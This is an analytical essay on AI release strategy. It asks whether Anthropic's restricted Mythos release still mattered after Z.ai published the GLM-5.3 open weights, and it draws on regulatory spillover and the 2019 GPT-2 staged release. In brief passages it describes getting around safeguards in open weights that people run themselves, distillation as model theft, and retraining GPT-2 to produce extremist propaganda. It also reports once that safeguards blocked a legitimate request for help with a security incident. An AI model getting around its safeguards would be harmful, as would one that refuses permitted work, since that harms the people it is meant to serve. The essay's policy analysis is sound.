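# When one AI developer's cautious release still matters after rivals ship freely

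## What cautious release is, and what a fast follower changes

Cautious release is any deliberate limit an AI developer sets on who may use a finished model, when, and on what terms. The limit can be a delay, a release in steps, access for vetted users only, or written rules on what people may do with the model (a usage policy). The usual motive is fear of misuse, since a model that helps software maintainers find security holes can also help criminals find them. But these limits bind only the developer that sets them. Other developers build similar models, sometimes within months, and some publish their models' parameters (open weights) for anyone to download, run and alter.

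On 7 April 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not offer to the general public. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. It did not expect the head start to last, writing that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

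On 14 August the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes the second figure to Claude Fable 5, the same model with its cybersecurity safeguards in place. Z.ai planned to publish the weights about two weeks later. They are now on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, whose counter has shown about 410,000 downloads in a month. Whether Anthropic's restraint achieved anything depends on how people used the months in between, and on whether Z.ai or any government would have acted differently without it.

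### From closed to open

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Everything, though only insiders can study the model | Google's Imagen |
| Staged | Smaller versions or limited access first, more later | Watch for harm and stop before the next step | GPT-2, over nine months in 2019 |
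| Hosted | A web page or chat window | Monitor use, filter requests, ban accounts, withdraw the model | Midjourney |
| API (a connection for other software) | The ability to build products on the model | The same, and set conditions for those products | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components such as training data | Set licence terms, with little power to enforce them | Meta's OPT-175B |
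| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | Publish fixes that users may ignore | BLOOM |

Vetted access has no row of its own because Solaiman treats it as a separate choice. A developer can restrict a hosted model to approved people, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or it can restrict a download. Restricting a hosted model gives the developer much more control. An approved user might share a password, but the developer can cancel it. An approved downloader can pass on the model itself, and the list of approved users then does little to limit access, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in March 2023.

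The hosted levels are best suited to what *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named structured access, in which people use a model through an interface that the developer controls and never hold the model itself. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Structured access requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what. OpenAI, for instance, divided uses of GPT-3 into those it generally allowed, those it banned (such as spam) and those it judged case by case. Use controls do little without the second set, controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from retraining the safeguards away or building a copy without them.

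Shevlane also explains why holding back part of a model's files is a poor alternative. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was unusable until a user found a substitute for that code, and then it could produce offensive text as well as harmless text. Withholding some of the files therefore can't limit people to harmless uses. Shevlane does not count GPT-2's staged release as structured access either, because OpenAI could not control each version once it was out.

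The power to withdraw a model has already been used. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens, and that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 altogether. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. One day after the restrictions, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the open-weight predecessor of GLM-5.3, and no later American or Chinese order could recall the downloaded copies.

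*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai co-wrote, calls open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. After an open release, the developer also can no longer see what people do with the model, and a determined person with a copy can get around safeguards built into the weights. CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, found GLM-5.2 somewhat more resistant to manipulative prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who run such a model on their own machines can still get around its safeguards.

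Two things limit this loss of control. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors for that reason. Companies that rent out access to open models also know which models they are running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. Neither limit helps much against a capable group with its own hardware.

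### How a follower arrives

A release decision affects only some of the ways rivals can get a comparable model, and independent development is the hardest to influence. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, from two closed models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two companies making such jumps in the same month suggests common causes, such as growing computing power and widely known training methods, more than copying.

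Published methods help rivals replicate a model faster. Solaiman lists technical papers, training code and configuration settings among the components that make replication easier, and notes that developers withhold them for commercial reasons as well as for fear of misuse. Rivals learn that a capability is achievable even from an announcement with no technical content.

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, so it requires only access to those outputs. Shevlane calls it "model stealing" and suggests limiting how many questions each user may ask. The developer's choice about release matters a good deal here, because a model with fifty vetted customers offers far fewer opportunities for distillation than one with millions of anonymous customers.

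A company gains little by withholding a model if it secures the weights badly, because they can leak or be stolen. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, meant to host the model for a while before publishing its weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) points out that thieves can also take weights from the developer's own servers, possibly before any release.

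By Z.ai's account, GLM-5.3 is closest to independent development. The company attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training of a base model it already had, and told Reuters that it had used longer and more varied task environments. If this account is complete, Anthropic could not have stopped GLM-5.3's development by limiting who could use Mythos.

### Direct and indirect effects

Caution can matter directly by changing what people can do and when. A delay may postpone harmful use. It may also create a preparation window, a period in which chosen defenders have a capability that attackers lack. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release decisions, explains why this window is valuable. A defender must build and test a patch for a flaw, while an attacker only has to turn the flaw into a weapon, so giving both sides the same model on the same day speeds up the attacker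 more. Giving defenders a head start offsets that advantage.

But the same restriction also keeps the model from defenders who weren't chosen to receive access. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, list this as the lasting drawback of restricted access. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that withholding delays only those who have no other route to a similar capability, and that these may be small security teams more often than well-funded attackers.

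The indirect effect comes from influencing other people's decisions. A rival may adopt a similar limit, or a legislature may require all companies to follow one company's practice. The original restraint can then matter long after its direct effect has ended. The GLM-5.3 release shows some sign of this. Z.ai delayed the weights, gave selected partners early access, and described the plan in language that, Baptista and Chen noted, echoed Project Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told them this was the first time, to Wagner's knowledge, that a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds.

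This suggests influence, but resemblance is weak evidence of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that the safety frameworks several leading developers have published since 2023 are similar in many ways. Developers facing the same dangers and the same critics might have written similar documents independently. It also matters how much a follower copies. Z.ai copied the head start for partners but rejected the lasting restriction, arguing that small teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

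The indirect effect can even be the opposite of what was intended, because limits send customers elsewhere. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in involving OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its legitimate requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2. If this happened often enough, the follower would gain customers by having fewer limits.

### Marginal risk

Both effects need a baseline. The standard one comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who ask of any open model how much it adds to the risk that society already faces from closed models and older technology such as web search. The same idea applies to any release:

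marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Kapoor and colleagues break the estimate of marginal risk into six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, presents evidence of what the model adds, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. When they applied the steps themselves, they found that the marginal risk of open models was low for automated discovery of software flaws, where attackers already had good tools, and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The finding on software flaws concerned the models of early 2024, and it would be a mistake to apply it to Mythos or GLM-5.3.

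A fast follower raises the risk that exists without the release, which is the baseline subtracted to get marginal risk. In April 2026, few attackers could get anything like Mythos without a public release. By September they could get GLM-5.3, an open model, so the marginal risk of releasing Mythos had fallen even though Mythos had not changed. How far it had fallen depends on the use. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, Reuters reported scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 is a good substitute for finding flaws but a worse one for producing working attacks, so limiting Mythos still withholds some capability from people who want those attacks.

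The reasoning is sound for a single decision but hazardous when developers use it repeatedly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers measure risk against different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. It warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which small increases in risk accumulate. For example, if every developer accepts a release that adds no more than 5 units of risk to what is already available, four releases in a row could add 20 units without anyone breaking a rule.

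The problem gets worse if companies count models that rivals have not released yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how each company may then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The prediction that "someone will publish this anyway" is sometimes correct, but a developer can also make it come true by acting on it. The argument deserves much more weight when a substitute already exists and an outsider has tested it.

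### Four questions for each case

A cautious release that looks futile by one measure may have achieved a lot by another, so it helps to ask the same four questions about every case: who was delayed, for how long, whether rivals copied the restraint, and whether the leader later relaxed it.

Withholding a model delays some people longer than others, because a state intelligence service, a teenager with a grudge and a volunteer who maintains an open-source library have very different alternatives to it. It does good to the extent that it delays likely attackers longer than it delays the people defending against them.

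The length of the delay is the lag between the leader's model and the first comparable one, and the main difficulty is deciding which models are comparable. AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, depending on whether the tasks were narrow or long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks that mostly measure the ability to construct attacks. The lag for a single release can therefore be short for one purpose and long for another. The first follower may also be a closed model with its own safeguards, which ends the leader's commercial advantage but gives attackers little.

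Copying is easiest to establish when a rival cites the leader's example or accepts a burden it had previously refused. Without either of these, a similar policy could have other causes. It also matters whether the copied limit lasts. A two-week delay before an irreversible release is useful if partners fix important flaws in that time, but it is a much smaller concession than keeping the weights closed.

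A leader loosening its own limits is the most ambiguous of the four signs. Anthropic began with roughly 50 partners, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 more in June. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to security professionals who qualify. A company might loosen its limits this way because a rival had made them pointless or because they had served their purpose. Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class at scale, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, so the wider access in October is consistent with the original plan and doesn't by itself show that competition forced the change.

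## How strict jurisdictions pull laxer ones up, and whether a single company can

A cautious release can still matter after rivals catch up if it changes what those rivals, or lawmakers, do. Most of the evidence on this kind of influence concerns governments. Some strict jurisdictions have raised standards far beyond their borders, a pattern the political scientist David Vogel named the California effect in *Trading up* (1995).

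A strict jurisdiction's rule can spread in two ways. The spread is de facto when companies choose to apply the rule everywhere, usually because making one product costs less than making two. It is de jure when other governments write the rule into their own law. A company's release policy doesn't legally bind its rivals, so they will follow it only if they choose to or a government requires it.

### Car emissions

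A 1959 state law required California's health officials to set limits on car exhaust, and during the 1960s state agencies developed the country's first vehicle emission standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). The first federal law on vehicle emissions, in 1965, left states free to write their own rules. Several did, and carmakers complained of an "anarchic patchwork". In 1967 Congress banned state standards for new cars but let California apply for a waiver.

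Ten years later Congress let other states adopt California's standards. A state had to copy them exactly and give carmakers at least two years' notice, according to the Office of the New York State Attorney General's *Comment on CARB’s Sept. 22, 2025 Emergency Amendment and Adoption* (2025), which six states sent to Californian regulators. Carmakers therefore never had to meet more than two sets of standards, and every state that joined enlarged the market for "California cars".

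New York was the first state to adopt California's vehicle emission standards, in 1990, starting with 1993 models. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of them. California estimates that it and these states account for about 40% of newly registered cars and other light vehicles in the United States. Congress also tightened federal limits to California's level in 1990 and again allowed California to go further, according to a passage by Vogel quoted in Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*. Twelve eastern states asked to adopt the new Californian limits in 1994, and Vogel expected those limits to become the basis of the next federal ones.

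Manufacturers complied because otherwise they would have lost every sale in the most populous state, and later in the states that joined it. The attorneys general also credit California's demands with speeding up technologies such as the catalytic converter, now standard equipment.

Cars are a weaker example of voluntary spread than the name "California effect" suggests. Carmakers could build one version for California and another for everyone else, and the two-standard system was designed with that possibility in mind. The stricter limits spread mainly because other states and Congress adopted them. Josephson's example of warning labels shows voluntary spread more clearly. Since 1986, California's Proposition 65 has required businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Adding a labelling machine to a production line costs a manufacturer less than running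 a separate line for California, so shoppers in other states see the warnings too.

California's influence over cars also depended on federal permission. Between 1967 and early 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused only one of the state's more than 100 waiver requests, and it withdrew one waiver, in 2019. In 2022 California required 35% of new cars sold in the state to be zero-emission for the 2026 model year, rising to 68% in 2030 and 100% in 2035, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *California, 10 Other States Sue Over U.S. Blocking Emissions Standards*. Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers lobbied for relief, and in 2025 Congress revoked the state's authority to ban new petrol cars.

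In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more California waivers to review. If Congress repealed them, carmakers would face no federal or state limits on greenhouse gases from exhaust (Guillén, 2026, *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw*). A federal judge blocked the EPA's move with a preliminary injunction on 2 September (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). Even a standard that has worked for decades can lose its force once powerful firms find it cheaper to fight than to meet.

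### Bradford's five conditions

Many Californian laws never spread. The state's rules on recreational marijuana and abortion, for instance, did not become national ones. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), a book about the European Union's influence on rules elsewhere, the legal scholar Anu Bradford set out to explain why some laws spread and others don't. Josephson summarises Bradford's five conditions for a law to spread. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a 2016 law on the handling of personal data, comes close to meeting them all.

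| Condition | Why the effect needs it | The GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Firms will bear a costly rule to keep a valuable market | Hundreds of millions of consumers with money to spend |
| Regulatory capacity | Firms can ignore a rule that nobody can enforce | Fines of up to 4% of a firm's global revenue |
| Strict standards | A lax rule changes nothing elsewhere | More demanding than most earlier privacy laws |
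| Targets that cannot move away (inelasticity) | Otherwise firms escape by relocating the regulated activity | The people whose data the law protects stay in Europe |
| Products costly to split by market (non-divisibility) | Otherwise firms comply in one place only | Data flows across borders, and separating Europeans' data is difficult |

The GDPR spread through both companies and governments. Companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global operations, as Crum (2025) recounts in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*. The regulation also inspired California's privacy act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law of 2020. Foreign governments had a practical reason to follow, since similar rules made it easier to exchange data with the EU.

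European copyright law had much less influence over Google Books, a service that lets people search scanned books. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, explains that Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" exception to copyright. Showing short extracts to European readers did not make Google liable in the EU, because the copying had happened elsewhere. Europe's market was large and its law strict, but Google could move the one activity the law covered and still serve European customers.

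A rule can also fail to spread when a firm can cheaply offer a different product in Europe. The EU's Digital Markets Act, for example, stops the largest platforms from favouring their own products in search results, but a platform can change its results only for users in Europe. For reasons like this, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected much of the act to have little de facto effect abroad.

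Bradford attributes the EU's power to market access. The EU can turn away a product that breaks its rules. It has had much less success exporting human rights standards to North Africa and the Middle East, because people can violate those standards without entering the European market.

### How strong the evidence is

Two studies of the car trade support the effect. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, analysed when 129 countries adopted car emission standards over twenty years and found a race to the top, in poor countries as well as rich ones. Saikawa attributes it to pressure from importing countries, since a country loses exports if its cars fail its customers' standards. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders* found a similar pattern among developing countries, where exporting more cars and parts to countries with strict standards tended to go with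 stricter standards at home. The two studies agree on the mechanism, but their findings are statistical associations, and countries that build cars for strict markets may differ in other ways.

The effect looks much weaker outside traded products. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking*, tested whether other states followed California in overall spending on pollution control between 1977 and 1994, and found "at best a minor role for California". This fits Bradford's theory. A factory in Ohio can sell its goods in California without meeting California's limits on factory smoke, so California has no way to press Ohio for cleaner factories.

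A strict rule can also be widely adopted and still achieve much less than it appears to. *Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations* (2012) modelled state limits on greenhouse gases from cars. Federal rules constrained each carmaker's average efficiency across the whole country, so selling more efficient cars in the strict states left room to sell less efficient ones elsewhere. In the simulation, this leakage cancelled 70 to 80% of the reductions from new cars in the strict states. A cautious AI release can lose some of its effect in much the same way when people who are turned away use another model.

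### When standards fall instead

Competition between jurisdictions can also lower standards. Wikipedia's *California effect* (2018) calls this the Delaware effect, after the American state, and describes it as a race to the bottom in which governments cut rules to attract businesses. Lancieri and colleagues explain when to expect such a race. A firm facing a new rule can comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity somewhere laxer and keep serving the same customers. Moving is attractive when it costs little and the original government can't stop the product at the border. The new host must also benefit. In their example, Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. It gained well-paid jobs and exports, while other EU countries bore some of the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then offered similar terms.

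The type of product matters a lot. Customs officers can seize a shipment of cars, but governments have struggled for years to block foreign gambling websites, and AI models are much more like the websites.

Governments can respond by extending their laws to conduct abroad. American and European competition authorities can prosecute a price-fixing agreement made in another country if it raises prices at home. Such laws are costly to enforce and can conflict with other countries' laws, so governments use them sparingly.

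### The 2022 forecast for EU AI rules

Siegmann and Anderljung applied Bradford's conditions to the EU's proposed AI Act in August 2022, before ChatGPT launched and almost two years before the EU adopted the final law. They forecast that parts of the proposal would spread de facto and de jure. The proposal placed its main duties on "high-risk" products, an estimated 5 to 15% of the EU market for AI. Within this group, they thought de facto spread was particularly likely for medical devices, some systems for managing workers, certain legal technology and some systems that sort people by biometric traits. They thought the requirements most likely to spread were those on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

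They expected less effect on products that companies already adapt to each region, such as credit scoring and many government systems. They thought bans on particular uses, including live facial recognition by police, had only a small chance of changing products abroad, while labels telling people they were dealing with AI had a "modest chance". The act might also affect general-purpose models, which were not high-risk under the proposal, because their developers would want products built on them to meet EU requirements by default. They expected the EU's close trading partners to borrow from the act, and China to borrow more than the United States.

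Their reasoning depends heavily on when in development a company must make a change. If compliance requires a different design from the start, selling a noncompliant version elsewhere means maintaining two products for years, so the company may prefer to sell the compliant one everywhere. If the company can add the change at the end, it can easily leave the change out for other markets.

Later writers doubted the forecast. Crum argued in 2025 that AI brings more uncertain dangers than data protection did and that its market may not settle around a few large firms, so governments would probably learn from one another without any of them setting the standard. Crum also thought it was too early to judge the act's influence from evidence. Lancieri and colleagues predicted that no jurisdiction would impose its AI rules on the rest, because governments think too much is at stake to accept foreign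 rules. Both arguments apply more strongly to the most capable models, where national rivalry is greatest, than to a medical device whose manufacturer wants to sell it in thirty countries.

### A company in California's place

California's most important power is barring carmakers that won't comply with its rules from selling in the state. A leading AI developer has no such power over its rivals. Anthropic can't stop Z.ai from selling a model, or giving one away, anywhere. It can only turn away its own customers, who may then go to Z.ai, as Hugging Face did. A developer's restrictions therefore tend to send sales to rivals that won't copy them.

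A developer has some power over companies that build products on its model. It can require them to follow its usage policy and cut off those that refuse. They will put up with demanding terms while no other model is good enough, so this power lasts about as long as rivals lag behind.

The other conditions are also only partly met. A developer knows its own model better than any regulator does and can watch how customers use it, but it can't inspect a rival's model or fine the rival for skipping a test. It can set rules as strict as it likes, but it can also drop them at short notice, so rivals have less reason to plan around them than around a law. Ending California's petrol-car ban, by contrast, took a vote in Congress and the president's signature, and California is still fighting the decision in court.

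Whether a rival would apply a copied precaution everywhere depends on the precaution. In estimates for possible Californian AI laws, Josephson gave privacy rules for training data about an 80% chance of spreading de facto, because huge datasets mix Californians' data with everyone else's. Rules triggered by the amount of computing power used in training got only about 20%, partly because a developer could save a less-trained copy of the model for other markets. Josephson also thought California lacked the public will to pass such rules.

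Developers add filters and customer vetting later still, and can vary them by country or even by customer, so a rival could vet users only in America. If the rival instead left dangerous material out of the training data, every user would get the same restricted model.

Partial compliance may also help less with AI than with car pollution. Each carmaker that complies removes some pollution, so California gains even if a few manufacturers hold out. But a single AI developer that releases a dangerous capability without limits may supply every attacker who wants it. Persuading four out of five rivals to be cautious could then achieve very little, unless the fifth is far behind or its model is hard to run.

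### Open weights and targets that move

Open weights badly weaken the condition that targets can't move away. A firm that evades regulation usually relocates and then has to find a way to reach its old customers. An open-weight developer can stay where it is while its model spreads, since anyone can copy the files at almost no cost and there is no shipment to seize. A developer that gives its model away also loses little direct revenue if a large market closes to it.

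Regulators can still reach some companies. The developer may sell a hosted version of the same model or want contracts with foreign companies, and it would risk losing that business by ignoring the rules. Companies that rent out access to open models need data centres and paying customers. A bank in Frankfurt has to obey European law whichever model it runs, so rules on use can bind it even where rules on development fail.

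Nobody can recall model weights once they have been downloaded, so pressure on an open-weight developer has to work before publication. A regulator has more time to act with a carmaker, because it can order the company to fix cars already sold.

### Substitutes for market access

Customers' buying rules are the closest substitute for California's power. A government department, hospital or bank that refuses to buy untested models closes a small market to developers that skip testing. Buyers have more influence if they set the same requirements, much as the states that joined California had to copy its standards exactly. A leading developer can show that a test or a form of vetting is practical, which lets buyers demand it from everyone. Buying rules put much less pressure on a developer that earns little from such customers.

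Firms can choose to follow a rule because it helps their reputation. Around the time the EPA withdrew California's waiver in 2019, four large carmakers voluntarily agreed to follow the state's emission rules, as the Los Angeles Times recalled in *17 states push EPA to revoke California’s ability to set its own* (2022). They may have wanted goodwill, but they also had reason to expect the waiver to return, as it did in 2022, so reputation may not have been their only motive. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that customers may trust an AI product more if it complies with EU rules. Crum adds that AI companies can't create enough trust by themselves and may want governments to vouch for them. A company's own promise of caution is a weaker signal than an outside check because a careless rival can publish similar promises.

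One company's precautions could make rivals that skip them more likely to be held liable. When courts judge whether a company took reasonable care, they often consider what its competitors do. Once a leading developer has shown that it can vet users of a dangerous capability at reasonable cost, a rival will find it harder to argue in court that vetting was impractical. But the injured person must trace the harm to a particular model and sue a developer whose assets the court can reach. Both are difficult when someone has altered an open model and run it privately.

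Hiring gives a cautious developer some influence over its rivals. If enough skilled researchers preferred to work for careful companies, careless ones would have to become more careful or pay more. This depends on the companies recruiting from the same people, which is far more plausible for two companies in San Francisco than for one there and one in Beijing.

A later law can compel rivals in a way the company can't, because a government can close its market to a developer that won't comply. A company that already pays for a precaution has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for it too. Vogel titles one chapter "Baptists and bootleggers in the United States", after the term for alliances between people who support a rule on principle and businesses that profit from it. Siegmann and Anderljung describe a related path, in which companies that already follow a strict rule make it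 cheaper for another government to adopt that rule. Companies can also oppose stricter rules, as the campaign by Toyota and General Motors shows. A leading developer is more likely to support a law if it can comply more cheaply than its rivals can.

Cautious release can also help lawmakers by serving as a trial. When Congress debated California's waiver in 1967, Representative John Moss of California argued that the state offered "a unique laboratory" for developing pollution controls that the whole country could use. An AI developer that tries vetted access or a staged release can provide the same kind of evidence even if no rival copies it.

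However, copying a pioneer can also spread its flaws. Almada and Radu (2024) warn in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that countries imitating the EU's AI Act will also import its weak protection of fundamental rights, because the act borrows its methods from product safety law. A company designs its release policy around its own products and customers, so a legislature that turned the policy into law could repeat its omissions across the whole industry.

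## GPT-2, 2019: a nine-month staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version. It could not stop others from building a similar model, because other researchers knew the method, the training text came from the public web, and a university group could get the computing power. Anyone else who held back would be doing so by choice, which makes GPT-2 a good early test of whether one company's caution can spread without a law requiring it.

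GPT-2 learned by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for a page in fairly coherent prose. In OpenAI's best-known sample, GPT-2 was given an opening about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and wrote the rest of the news story, including a biologist from the University of La Paz. But OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the model produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

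OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers and policy staff, describes how the worry grew inside the company. A senior employee remembered people saying "don't release this before the midterms", the US elections of November 2018. Then in January 2019, Google researchers listed writing "realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar design. The employee said this made OpenAI want to speak first, because it did not expect Google to dwell on the dangers.

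### Four steps in 264 days

In February OpenAI released the smallest of four models, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the larger models, the training code and the dataset, and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It first called the plan a "staged release" in May, when it published the second model.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Released alongside | What OpenAI reported at the time |
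|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Paper and text-generation code | Concern about deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection | Many groups could already train a model this capable |
| 20 August | 774 million | A model contract for sharing unreleased systems, and a technical report | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, but none had published the full size |
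| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text | No strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI's early posts gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million parameters. The first model released was only 8% of the size of the full one, as MIT Technology Review pointed out, so for the first few months the public had a much weaker system than the one the press had covered.

Between releases, OpenAI monitored how people used the smaller models and gave some outsiders the larger ones under contract. By August it had named four partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on measuring the model's biases. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether GPT-2's output became harder to detect after someone retrained the model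 on specialised text.

### What the studies found

In one group of the Cornell study, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first selected the samples, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects a human and a model working together. Cornell researchers later scored the credibility of three model sizes out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model got 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small final gain made it more inclined to publish the full model. This was a marginal-risk argument that used OpenAI's own previous release as the baseline. It would have been less reassuring if OpenAI had used the 355-million model, released in May, because the gain over that model was larger.

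The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. This established that misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group wanted to use a model to write propaganda or would have found it more useful than a human volunteer.

Detection went less well than OpenAI had hoped. In August it put the accuracy of existing methods in the low to mid 90s, in percent, and thought a working system would need 99.9% or more. The detector it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's text. If 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website were machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds of post would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 495 human posts, so about five in six flagged posts would be false alarms. OpenAI concluded that platforms would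 need to combine detectors with human judgment and information about the accounts that posted the text. It also expected detection to get harder as models grew, and conceded that publishing its detector would help adversaries evade it.

OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 to help with spam and phishing, but it had found no code or instructions for misuse and no actual cases of it. It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

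### Rivals that waited

Several groups trained similar models in 2019 and withheld the large ones. Hugging Face, then a chatbot company that usually published its work, wrote in May that it was "aligning ourselves with OpenAI in not releasing a bigger model until they do". The Israeli company AI21 released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. It said it thought the fake-news risk was overstated, but was following OpenAI's lead out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question.

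These two cases are good evidence of influence, since both companies named OpenAI as their reason for holding back and neither seems likely to have done so otherwise. But their motives were surprisingly social. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work the company had borrowed from heavily, and that everyone assumed the full release was coming soon anyway. Waiting a few months as a courtesy is a small sacrifice, and it is much less clear that either company would have waited two years with customers asking for the model.

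The chip maker NVIDIA trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model in August and did not publish the weights. An OpenAI employee attributed this to fear of bad publicity, which is plausible, but the employee had an interest in the answer. NVIDIA did publish its training code, which helped it sell chips and made it easy for anyone with enough chips to build a similar model.

The team behind Grover, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, disagreed with OpenAI's approach but copied part of it. Grover was a model like GPT-2, built to write fake news so that the team could study how to detect it. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. In May the team published the smaller models and withheld the largest. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that an immediate full release might "rub people the wrong way". When researchers emailed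 to ask for the largest model, Zellers searched for their names online before sending it. The team also published its training code, which turned out to matter more than the withheld weights.

The best-known case is Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who announced in June 2019 that he had replicated the full GPT-2. According to his technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, the work took about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, with free computing from a Google research programme. Leahy later valued that computing at around $43,000 and said the code OpenAI had already published was "basically 80% of what you need". He planned to release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

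OpenAI's policy staff talked to Leahy about Russian disinformation, among other dangers, but he was still inclined to publish. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the safety of very advanced AI, changed his mind. Shlegeris did not think that releasing GPT-2 would do much harm. He argued that some later model would be truly dangerous, and that by then researchers needed to be used to letting one another take time over a release. Leahy agreed at once and withheld the model.

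Leahy's model was much worse than he had believed. In an *Addendum* he compared it with GPT-2 on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On one standard test GPT-2 scored 18.67 and his model 43.79; on another the scores were 8.63 and 109.47. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. By then he had also published a model slightly larger than OpenAI's second one. Withholding the weights therefore kept very little capability from anyone, though he thought they might have given somebody a head start on a better copy. His decision is still evidence that an argument about norms can persuade an outsider who owes the leading developer nothing and was not persuaded by the argument about direct harm.

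### The Brown replica and the models that followed

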